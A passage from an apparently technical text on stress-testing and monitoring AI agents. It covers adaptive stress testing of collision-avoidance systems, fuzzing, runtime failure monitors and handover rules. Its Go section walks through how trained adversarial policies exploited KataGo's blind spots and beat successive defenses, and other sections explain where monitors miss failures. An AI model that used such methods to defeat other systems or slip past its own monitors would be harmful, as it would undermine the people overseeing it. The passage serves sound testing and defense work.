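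Suppose that 1% of scenes take place at night in the rain, and that the agent fails in one in 1,000 of those and never elsewhere. The overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so the expected number of failures in 10,000 random tests is 0.1. If the tester instead draws half of the scenes from rainy nights, the expected number is five. To correct for the oversampling, the tester counts each failure as 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. Five failures then give an estimated rate of 5 × 0.02 / 10,000, which is again one in 100,000.

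The best choice of tests depends on the goal. To find a failure, the tester should run the situation that scores highest. To estimate the failure rate with the least random variation, the tester should pick each situation in proportion to its probability of occurring, p(x), multiplied by the square root of its failure probability. If two kinds of scene are equally common and one is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, that one should get ten times as many tests.

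The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as the tester has some chance of picking every situation in which the agent can fail. Even so, nearly every individual estimate can be too low. Suppose a blind spot occurs once in 100,000 episodes and always causes a failure, but the tester picks it only once in 10 million tests because the predictor has rated it as safe. In 10,000 tests, there is a 99.9% chance that it never comes up, which gives an estimated failure rate of zero. If it does come up, it almost always does so only once, and that failure counts as 100, which gives an estimate of 1%.

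This could happen if the final agent fails in situations that the weaker versions handled well, for example because it learned a risky shortcut late in training. One safeguard is to draw half of the tests at random from ordinary situations. No single failure can then count as more than two failures, and the tests are at least as likely to find an unexpected blind spot as random testing with half as many episodes.

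### Searching for the likeliest path to a failure

Some failures depend on a sequence of events, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles, more than on where the episode starts. Adaptive stress testing uses a second learner to choose these events, known as disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give this learner the following reward:

| Point in the run | Learner's reward |
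|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p(x given s), the log probability of disturbance x in state s |
| End, with a failure | R_E, a fixed bonus |
| End, without a failure | −d, where d is the distance by which the run missed a failure |

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the learner receives more reward for finding more probable failures. Suppose one crash requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and another requires three with a probability of 1 in 10 each. The log rewards add up to −9.2 for the first crash and −6.9 for the second, so the second gives a higher reward. The gap between the bonus and the miss penalty has to be large enough that a likely near miss does not give a higher reward than a less likely failure. The miss distance also shows which of two harmless runs came closer to a failure. Without it, the learner would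 have little to learn from at first.

The method can also test software whose internal state is hidden. The learner chooses seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly, and it returns to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds. A tree search devotes more runs to the seed sequences that have produced the highest rewards. The output is a list of seeds that reproduces the best run exactly.

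Lee and colleagues applied this to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The attacker was the learner here, and ACAS X was not trained by trial and error. The attacker controlled how the simulated pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The pilots always obeyed instructions, but with a delay of five seconds for the first and three for later ones. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

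The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. Where the search found no failure, we can't tell whether the system was safe or the search missed a sequence that leads to one.

One of the three-aircraft failures was clearly systematic. ACAS X coordinated the aircraft in pairs, so that one would climb and the other descend. An aircraft that received conflicting messages from the other two was supposed to stay level while they flew around it. In rare cases all three received conflicting messages, so they got the same instruction and kept converging without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Under the simulation model, this failure's probability density was nearly six billion times that of another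 three-aircraft failure, in which one plane was trapped between two others.

A crash does not reveal a blind spot if no action could have avoided it, as may be the case when an oncoming car swerves into the agent's lane at the last moment. Lee and colleagues provide a partial check by running two systems side by side and rewarding the attacker when one fails and the other does not. They compared a later ACAS X prototype with its predecessor, TCAS, over 2,700 starting encounters. Of the 27,000 best runs, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and a search for the reverse found 39.

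A success by the other system suggests that the failure was avoidable. In some of the ACAS X failures, TCAS issued its instructions earlier. The evidence is not conclusive, however, because the same seeds can produce different disturbances once the two systems behave differently.

The most likely path to a failure is also a poor measure of the total risk. Suppose one crash has a probability of 1 in 1,000, while 500 variants of another crash each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The variants have a combined probability of 5%, but the search would return the single crash because it is the most likely path. Developers still need random simulation or importance sampling to estimate the overall failure rate.

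In 2026, Sitorus and colleagues extended the method to ships. They trained one attacking policy on 100 traffic scenarios, instead of starting a new search for every encounter as Lee and colleagues had. The policy steered two other ships toward a ship with a collision-avoidance system, and could change each one's course up to five times. It caused collisions in 67% of 100 scenarios, averaged over five training runs. The runs took more than five days on average with 64 processor cores. The trained policy can also attack another version of the collision-avoidance system, although it may need further training to do this effectively.

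The attacker had a memory of earlier observations because it could observe only part of the simulator's true state. A version without memory caused collisions in 65% of scenarios, ranging from 58% to 71% across runs, which overlapped with the range of 64% to 69% for the version with memory. Memory may have made the results more consistent, but five runs are too few to be sure.

The reward favored courses that would intercept the ship and discouraged abrupt turns, so the other ships behaved like smooth but hostile pursuers. Because their behavior was not based on a model of how often real crews make such maneuvers, the 67% figure is not an estimate of the risk at sea.

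### Fuzzing and search-based testing

Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. To fuzz a policy, the tool starts with a collection of valid scenarios, changes one at random and runs the policy in it. The change might move a wall or make another car faster. If it brings the policy closer to a failure or leads to behavior not seen before, the tool adds the new scenario to the collection. The tool repeats these steps and returns the scenarios in which the policy failed. Search-based testing is similar but optimizes an explicit score, often with an evolutionary algorithm that also combines parts of two promising scenarios.

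*Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* describes a search for failures in reinforcement learning agents that, on average, navigated three-dimensional mazes about as well as people. By optimizing the maze layout, the researchers found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, in which the agents never reached the goal.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found in an experiment with eight autopilots that passing a hard driving test generally does not guarantee passing easier ones, though testers often assume it does. A search limited to extreme conditions can therefore miss failures in easier ones. Any method that scores scenarios by difficulty, such as heavier traffic or shorter distances, instead of by signs of failure has this problem.

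The search also needs a way to recognize a failure. Collisions are easy to recognize, but many other errors are difficult to identify because, for example, several routes through a crowded room may be equally good. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) calls the lack of a dependable pass/fail test the main obstacle in this field. Its title names two methods that can be used without one. Metamorphic testing checks a relation between two runs, for example that a car brakes at about the same point when the whole scene is mirrored. Differential testing compares two systems, or two versions of one system, in the same scenario.

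Neither can establish an error on its own. Two versions can choose different but equally safe routes, or both choose the same wrong action. Mirroring the scene would not reveal the ambulance error either, because the car would drive on in both the original and the mirrored scene.

The 2025 paper also argues that failures in conditions close to normal operation are often more important in practice than those in artificial edge cases. Fuzzing does not favor near-normal conditions by default. If the search is scored only on crashes, it can end up favoring scenes that would never occur, such as five cars braking at random on an otherwise empty road. Adaptive stress testing discourages this through the probability term in its reward. A fuzzer needs limits on how far it can change a scenario, or a penalty for unrealistic scenarios.

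### Opponents trained to beat a Go program

In a two-player game, training an opponent to beat the policy can reveal its failures. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo was trained with reinforcement learning on games against itself, and it uses tree search to look ahead before each move.

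The attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's neural network about any position, which let it predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead, but it had no access to the network's weights. Because the attacker started with random play, it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one that searched further ahead.

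The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker.

The second attacker exploited a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. It won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo, even when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. The unpatched version still lost 72% of games when it used 10 million steps per move. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

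Neither attacker was a strong player in general, and human experts could learn the ring attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer then started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 version of KataGo, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. Tseng and colleagues then tested this defense and two others against newly trained attackers. In the second defense, attacker and defender took turns training for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

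| Defense | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Stone gift (new trick) | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
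| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing.

The defenses did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the table won 81% of games at 512 search steps but only 4% at 4,096. The original ring attack had been very effective against the undefended program at 4,096 steps. Still, the new attacker reached 81% with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender.

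The nine-round experiment also shows that training the program on individual failures did not teach it a general defence. Every attacker used a ring, but the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. A human player can defend against all these variations in much the same way. The program usually learned to beat the attackers it had met, but not the next variation.

The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to evaluate such rings correctly. *ResTNet* (2024) tested a network that alternates the two designs. In games with ring patterns, this cut the original attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, KataGo's other defenses also resisted existing attackers more easily than new ones, so training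 a new attacker against the hybrid network would be a harder test.

The same pattern had appeared in an earlier experiment with simulated robots, described on AIhub. A policy retrained against one attacker became robust to it, but repeating the attack method produced a new attacker that could beat the retrained policy. The new attacker had to physically trip its opponent, whereas the earlier one had won by flailing around, so the retraining had probably removed one weakness but not all of them.

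### Grouping failures into regions

A search tends to return whichever failure is easiest to reach. Wang and colleagues found the ring weakness only after they blocked the passing trick. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the attacks, argued that the search should produce a list of distinct exploits. One way to do this is to block or penalize each known failure and search again. Another is to reward the search for finding failures that differ from earlier ones.

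Even a long list of failures contains only individual situations, so it doesn't show where each of the policy's blind spots begins and ends. Suppose a search returns 40 crashes of a simulated car. The developers could record features of every run, such as speed, weather and maneuver, and train a small decision tree to separate the crashes from the successful runs. Each branch of the tree is then a readable rule, such as "merging from the left in rain at more than 60 km/h", which might cover 34 of the 40 crashes.

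With only 40 crashes and many features, a rule can fit by coincidence, so the developers should test it on new scenes. If the car crashes in 170 of 200 new scenes that match the rule and in 4 of 200 that narrowly miss it, the rule describes a real failure region. The six original crashes that the rule doesn't cover may belong to another region or be slips. Rerunning those scenes with different random events could help tell which.

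To estimate how common the problem is, the developers need to know how often the rule applies in ordinary driving. The 34 crashes don't show this, because the search kept returning to places where it had already found crashes. If the rule applies in one scene in 10,000 and the car crashes in 85% of those scenes, the region accounts for about 8.5 crashes per 100,000 scenes.

Lee and colleagues grouped their two-aircraft failures by hand. The groups included altitude crossings during the pilot's delay, fast turns, sudden vertical maneuvers, and pilots initially flying against the instruction. Few failures had a single cause. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay, but they were also turning toward each other, and one had already changed its vertical speed twice. Developers who give such a case only one label may fix one factor and leave the others in place. Lee and colleagues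 mention automatic categorization as an alternative to grouping by hand.

In a simulator, developers can also test what caused a failure by replaying it, removing one factor at a time and checking whether the crash still happens. If removing the turn prevents the crash but removing the change in speed does not, the turn belongs in the description of the region.

Another approach is to test a grid of situations from the start. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* varied the car's starting state and two other quantities. It classed a starting state as an "overall failure" if the autopilot failed from it for every combination of the other two. This finds whole regions of failure directly, but the number of tests grows quickly with the number of quantities. With ten values for each quantity, three quantities require 1,000 runs and six require a million.

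Developers can describe a failure region using any feature in the simulator if they only want to repair the policy or decide where not to deploy it. If the agent is supposed to recognize the region and ask for help, the description has to use features the agent can perceive.

### Failures that the simulator cannot show

All these methods search only the situations the simulator can produce. If the simulator has no ambulances, the search can try every combination of traffic and weather without finding the ambulance error. An estimated failure rate of one in a million would then apply only to a world without ambulances.

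The test simulator can include things that the training simulator lacked. If the developers add emergency vehicles, a search may find almost immediately that the policy doesn't pull over for them, but only if the developers have defined that as a failure. A car that keeps driving in front of an ambulance may not hit anything, so a search that counts only collisions could miss the error. The developers need to think of both the ambulance and the duty to pull over, or learn about them from real driving.

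Simulators also leave out physical details. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four robot policies on an inexpensive real arm with loose joints, delayed responses and imprecise motors. Three were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, and the fourth was a simpler policy trained by imitation. The policies lost their grip, repeated movements without making progress or missed a target that required precision. Some continued after a step had failed, for example by trying to carry an object they had not picked up.

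Yu and Qiu argue that simulation often hides such failures. They tested only on the real arm, so their experiment does not measure how many failures a simulator would have missed. Real tests are slow. Each policy had 20 attempts at each of four tasks, and even 20 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.

A simulator can also produce failures that would be much less likely in reality. Some of the simulated near collisions involving ACAS X happened because an aircraft suddenly climbed or dived toward another. The real system makes such behavior less likely by alerting pilots to nearby traffic well before it tells them to maneuver, but the simulator did not model this effect. It also assumed perfect sensors, so it could not reveal failures caused by measurement noise.

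## Warning signals while the policy is running

Any search in a simulator will miss some failures, so developers also monitor policies in use. At each step, a runtime monitor runs a failure predictor on what the policy observes, computes or does. If the monitor raises an alarm, the system can stop, call a person or switch to a stronger policy.

Two of the policies discussed here were trained with reinforcement learning. One plays the platform game CoinRun, and the other lands a simulated spacecraft. The robot policies learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. Most of them plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first part and then plan again.

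### Confidence and disagreement

The simplest signals come from the probabilities that a policy π assigns to its possible actions. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can yield control to an expert, includes three:

maximum probability = p₁

margin = p₁ − p₂

entropy = −Σ π(a | o) log π(a | o)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the highest and second-highest probabilities, and the sum runs over all actions. A low maximum probability, a low margin or a high entropy indicates uncertainty.

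Margin and entropy can give opposite results. If three actions have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the margin is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.80. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the margin drops to 0, which indicates more uncertainty, but the entropy also drops, to 0.69, which indicates less.

All three measures detect hesitation, which is not always a sign of trouble. For example, a policy that can pass an obstacle equally well on either side may split its probability evenly between the two. The measures also miss errors that the policy makes confidently. *SAFE* (2025) tested four measures of this kind on vision-language-action models, using the probabilities of the tokens that encode each movement. Their average AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, at best a little better than guessing.

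Another signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained on different random samples of the same data. If each of M models predicts the next state, the score is

z = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝₘ − s̄‖²

where ŝₘ is the prediction of model m and s̄ is the average prediction. Three models that predict positions of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 have a score of 0.007, while predictions of 3, 5 and 7 give 2.67. Disagreement tends to be high where training data was scarce. It cannot reveal an error that all the models learned from the same data. If none of the data included an ambulance, for example, the models may all agree that driving on is safe.

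### Unfamiliar observations

Deep SVDD and random network distillation are two common novelty detectors, also called out-of-distribution detectors. Deep SVDD trains a network φ to map familiar inputs close to a central point c, and scores an input o by the squared distance ‖φ(o) − c‖². Random network distillation trains a network f on familiar inputs to reproduce the output of another network, g, whose weights are random and fixed. Its score is ‖f(o) − g(o)‖, which is usually higher for unfamiliar inputs because f was not trained on them.

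In a robot experiment, novelty detectors raised the false alarms that Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected from them. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, trained a policy to close a box with two simulated mobile robots, then changed the size of the box. The policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that compared the robots' observations with those from earlier successful runs raised an alarm in all of these successes.

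Observations can also look normal while actions have unusual effects. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a spacecraft-landing policy trained with deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights and introduced nine types of fault, with 20 flights for each. One detector was an ensemble of dynamics models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. Its score is the smallest squared error among many sampled predictions:

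z = min ‖s_{t+1} − ŝ_{t+1}‖²

This detector had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, compared with 0.72 for ensemble disagreement. The following table shows how well the best detector for each fault did.

| Fault | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Noisy, missing or shuffled sensor readings | 0.998 or higher |
| Larger movements after every action | 0.93 |
| Engine command that gets stuck | 0.92 |
| Movements that gradually become larger | 0.87 |
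| Delayed observations | 0.70 |
| Larger movements only when the main engine fires | 0.64 |

Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a normal state from a few steps earlier. The dynamics models detected them best, since the old state did not fit the latest action.

A detector that ranked well could still raise the alarm late. The dynamics detector's threshold was the highest score it gave to a set of normal transitions, and its average delay was 272 steps out of a maximum of 334. A detector based on simple statistics of the recent past, such as averages and trends, had an average delay of 49 steps and an AUROC of 0.84.

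Mittag and colleagues also found that a detector can appear to detect faults because its score tends to rise during a normal flight. One detector had an AUROC of 0.90 when they compared its scores before and after a fault, but it also reached 0.81 on flights without any fault. When they compared faulty and normal flights at the same time step, its AUROC fell to 0.54.

The benchmark measures fault detection, not whether the spacecraft crashes. Five of the nine faults were edits to recorded flights, so the policy never had to react to them.

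### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a chosen false-alarm rate. Suppose a robot has completed a task 19 times, and the developers have recorded the monitor's highest score in each run. They accept an alarm in 10% of successful runs, so they set the threshold at the second-highest of the 19 scores. A new successful run causes an alarm only if its highest score is among the top two of all 20. If the 20 runs come from the same conditions, every rank is equally likely, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%.

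In general, with n runs and an accepted rate of α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The lowest rate that n runs can guarantee is 1/(n + 1). *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) used 20 successful runs per task in simulation and 10 in the real world. Under this rule, 20 runs can support a limit of about 5%, but 10 runs cannot support one below 9%.

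The guarantee covers only false alarms. A random number generator calibrated in the same way would raise an alarm in 10% of successful runs and 10% of failed ones. To catch a larger share of failures, the monitor has to give failed runs higher scores than successful ones.

Many monitors use a threshold that changes over time, since scores can rise or fall during a normal run. The guarantee still holds if developers calibrate the threshold curve for the whole run at once, but not if they calibrate each time step separately. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Real checks are usually correlated, so the increase is smaller, but the 5% limit still doesn't apply to the whole run.

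The guarantee also assumes that new successful runs resemble the calibration runs. Technically, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. New lighting, unfamiliar objects or a policy update can break this assumption, and a monitor is most needed under those conditions.

### Plans that keep changing

A robot that is about to fail may keep changing its plan. Agia and colleagues' monitor, Sentinel, checks for this in diffusion policies, which generate actions by turning random noise into a plan step by step. If a policy plans eight steps ahead, carries out two and plans again, the old and new plans overlap by six steps. Sentinel samples many plans each time and adds up the differences:

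η = Σ D(old plans for the overlap, new plans for the overlap)

D is a statistical distance between the two sets of plans. Comparing sets rather than single plans matters because a policy that can pass an obstacle on either side may go left in one sample and right in the next, even though its distribution over plans has not changed.

In the box-closing task, this signal caught 99% of failures that involved erratic behavior and raised no alarm in 94% of successful runs. It caught only 44% of failures in tests where the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by confidently putting an object in the wrong place. The second result matters more for blind spots, because a policy in a blind spot may fail without changing its plan.

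Sentinel therefore has a second part, a general-purpose vision-language model that takes a video of the run and classifies whether the robot is making progress. Together, the two parts caught 93% of the consistent failures, with a 7% increase in false alarms. GPT-4o, used as the vision-language model, took 14 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent a collision but may be fast enough when a robot has stalled. When given a single image instead of a video, it classified every run in the box-closing task as a failure.

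On a real robot that pushed a chair, the consistency signal detected eight of ten failures and the vision-language model detected nine. Together they detected all ten, with one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures, the true detection rate could still be as low as about 74%, at 95% confidence.

### Requiring two signals at once

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) found that scores accumulated over a whole run mostly detected failures late. This happened because failed runs often last longer than successful ones, which raises their totals even if nothing unusual happens at any one step. Their monitor, FIPER, adds up scores over a short recent window instead.

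FIPER combines two scores. The first uses random network distillation to measure how unfamiliar the observation is, after the policy's own image encoder has processed it. The second measures the uncertainty in the planned actions. FIPER samples many plans, sorts the actions for each future step into bins, and adds up the entropies:

action-chunk entropy = Ê(a_t) + Ê(a_{t+1}) + … + Ê(a_{t+H−1})

Ê is the estimated entropy for one step, and H is the length of the plan. If half the plans go left around an obstacle and half go right, their variance is high, but their entropy is fairly low because the actions form two tight clusters. Entropy is high when the plans scatter in all directions.

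FIPER raises an alarm only if novelty and action entropy are both above their thresholds. A policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene, so using novelty alone would cause many false alarms. Action entropy can also be high for a while in successful runs, for example because people demonstrated the task in different ways. Requiring both preserves the conformal limit on false alarms, because both scores cannot be high more often than either one is. If one high score were enough, that limit could double.

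Römer and colleagues tested diffusion and flow-matching policies, all trained by imitation. They used three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two tasks on real robots (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair). To cause failures, they changed conditions such as the size of the blocks or the starting position of the chair. They calibrated FIPER on 50 successful runs per simulated task and 10 per real one. The table gives alarm times as a share of the maximum run length, and only for failures that the monitor caught.

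| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high | Separate for each time step | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Both scores high | Conformal curve | 72% | 84% | 47% |
| Both scores high | Conformal constant | 59% | 87% | 45% |
| Either score high | Conformal constant | 93% | 43% | 20% |
| Either score high | Separate for each time step | 100% | 5% | 2% |

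The version that predicted 91% of failures also raised an alarm in 35% of successful runs. If 10% of a robot's runs would fail, only about 22% of that version's alarms would be correct. It also used the one type of threshold that the guarantee does not cover. With a conformal constant threshold, the either-score version caught 93% of failures instead of 59%, and caught them earlier, but it interrupted 57% of successful runs instead of 13%. The extra interruptions may be worthwhile if a failure could injure someone.

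Even with conformal thresholds, false-alarm rates were higher than the nominal rates, which averaged 5.5% across the settings tested. FIPER raised an alarm in 13% to 16% of successful runs. This does not contradict the conformal guarantee, because the tests included successful runs under changed conditions, which it does not cover.

FIPER's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was 0.78 across the five tasks. The best earlier method scored 0.69. FIPER's scores ranged from 0.66 for sorting blocks to 0.96 for pushing the chair.

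### Reading the policy's internal activations

A neural network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. They may contain evidence of failure that does not show in the actions. *SAFE* describes a probe, a small network that learns from these activations to predict failure. One version computes

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + … + σ(g(e_t))

where e_t is the activation vector at time t, g is the probe, and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The probe learns from successful and failed runs, and needs to know only how each run ended.

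The experiments used the vision-language-action models OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, with some tasks held out to test the probe. In simulation, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on those tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best other method, which measured distances to stored activations from successful and failed runs. For π0 on one benchmark, variation in the sampled gripper commands worked slightly better than the probe. But sampling several actions slows the robot down, while the probe adds less than a millisecond.

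*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kind of probe under conditions that differed more from its training data. On a real robot with new objects, clutter and different lighting, the original probe had an F1 score of 0.41 for π0, while raising an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised F1 to 0.54. For π0-FAST, the same change raised F1 from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 from always raising an alarm. Developers can therefore prepare a monitor for some changes if they can anticipate them.

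A probe's score does not show what went wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They named features after concepts such as "gripper near the bowl" and kept a name only if it still fitted on new runs. If the feature for closing the gripper becomes active while the feature for being near the bowl does not, the monitor can report that the policy is closing the gripper too early.

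On π0.5 in simulation, a monitor that used only the named features had an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for one that used all the activations. It raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs, compared with 6%, and its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began, compared with 25. The advantage did not carry over to a real robot, where the named features scored 0.70 on a task with a pot and a stove and 0.60 on stacking cups, both compatible with chance. The operator had cut off failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little for a monitor to detect.

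The explanations were less reliable than the alarms. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the active features, but for OpenVLA it identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases.

### Predicting what an action will lead to

A scene can look normal just before a bad action. ReAP, a monitor introduced by Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore scores both the current scene and the predicted result of the next actions. Its first part, a visual detector, learns from successful and failed runs to turn camera images into a compact description z and then into a risk score. The second part predicts how the planned actions will change that description:

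predicted risk = R(z_t + Δ(o_t, a_t, …, a_{t+H−1}))

R is the detector's risk function, Δ is the predicted change, and H is the number of actions considered. ReAP raises an alarm if the current or predicted risk is too high.

Liu and colleagues scored each monitor by averaging two numbers: the share of successful runs in which it raised no alarm, and a score that gives credit for each failure caught, with more credit for earlier alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, as does one that always raises an alarm at the first step. The results below are for simulated tasks.

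| Policy | ReAP | Visual detector alone | Best other monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.701 | 0.671 | 0.622 |
| π0 | 0.780 | 0.750 | 0.758 |
| π0.5 | 0.701 | 0.689 | 0.667 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.651 | 0.626 | 0.578 |

ReAP did best in all four settings, but most of its performance came from the visual detector. Adding the prediction raised the score by 0.012 to 0.030. The prediction depended on the planned actions, because replacing them with actions from another run of the same task lowered its score on OpenVLA from 0.683 to 0.618.

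Apart from ReAP, the best monitor in three of the four settings was a version of the *SAFE* probe. FIPER scored lower than ReAP in all four, though it learns only from successful runs, while ReAP also needs examples of failure. On OpenVLA, FIPER had higher balanced accuracy than ReAP (0.81 compared with 0.77), but its alarms came much later, on average 81% of the way through the run compared with 33% for ReAP, with missed failures counted as 100%.

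On a real robot, ReAP scored best on stacking plates and picking up cubes, but the *SAFE* probe scored better on folding cloth. The prediction added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy took to plan.

### When two situations give the same signal

The earlier objection to novelty detectors applies to all these signals. If a white van and an ambulance produce identical observations, the policy's action probabilities and activations are the same for both, and so is the predicted result of driving on. If the developers calibrate the monitor to raise an alarm for 5% of white vans, it will also raise one for only 5% of ambulances.

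A monitor might detect a difference after the car has driven on, for example if the ambulance brakes sharply, but by then the mistake has happened.

The objection is weaker if the input contains the difference and the policy has merely learned to ignore it. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, the game mentioned earlier in which agents ignore the coin once it is no longer at the end of the level. Their agent, trained by reinforcement learning, could ask for help from an expert, a second agent trained on the test levels.

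All five measures of confidence that were tested led to more reward than never asking for help, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, where the level ends, after it had passed the coin. Asking equally often but at random moments worked significantly better. Deep SVDD did only about as well as asking at random, even when it used the agent's internal activations.

To find out what information was available, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the expert should act. The first received the game image and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's activations and called the expert in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The image therefore contained the relevant information, but the activations apparently did not represent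 the coin.

The second controller still did far better than asking the expert at random. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were. Like the map of blind spots built from human feedback, it relied on a visible feature that happened to correlate with the hidden problem. Both controllers needed practice on the test levels, which developers would not normally have before deployment.

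Robot policies may keep more information in their activations than the CoinRun agent did. Vision-language-action models start from models trained on a wide range of images and text, whereas the CoinRun agent learned only from the reward for reaching the coin. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues could read every concept they tested from π0.5's activations. But those concepts, such as whether the robot had grasped an object, were relevant to the tasks, so the experiment does not show that a policy's activations also encode features that never mattered in training.

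A separate model can avoid this problem by processing the raw input, as ReAP's visual detector and Sentinel's vision-language model do. Such a model can use details that the policy ignores, but it must still recognize them as signs of failure, and it cannot recover details that the camera did not record.

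## Deciding when to hand over control and when to take it back

A failure predictor produces a score, and the agent still needs a rule for acting on it. For a single decision the rule is a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the agent fails if it acts alone, h the probability that the helper fails in the same situation, L the loss from a failure and c the cost of asking. The agent should hand over if

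(p − h) × L > c

If a failure carries a loss of 100, asking for help carries a loss of 5, and the helper fails 2% of the time, asking is worthwhile when the policy's probability of failure, p, is above 0.02 + 5/100, or 7%. At a risk of 10%, acting alone has an expected loss of 10, while asking has an expected loss of 2 + 5 = 7. At a risk of 5%, acting alone has the lower expected loss.

The helper's risk matters as much as the agent's, as these invented cases show:

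| Situation | Agent fails | Helper fails | Cost of acting alone | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 1% | 1% | 1 | 6 |
| Busy junction | 10% | 1% | 10 | 6 |
| Thick fog | 60% | 58% | 60 | 63 |

An agent that asked for help only when its own risk was highest would ask in the fog, where the helper is hardly better than the agent, instead of at the junction.

The rule also requires p to be a probability. Most of the warning signals described earlier are distances, entropies or other scores on an arbitrary scale. Conformal thresholds limit false alarms but don't account for the loss or the cost of asking. Developers can convert a score to a probability by counting how often past runs with similar scores failed. If 18 of 200 such runs failed, p is about 9% and the agent should ask.

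Small errors in p do little harm near the threshold. If the true risk is 8% and the agent estimates 6%, it wrongly acts alone and loses 1 on average. If the true risk is 60% and it estimates 1%, it makes the same mistake but loses 53 on average. Blind spots produce these larger errors because the agent is confident there.

### Learning what a helper is worth

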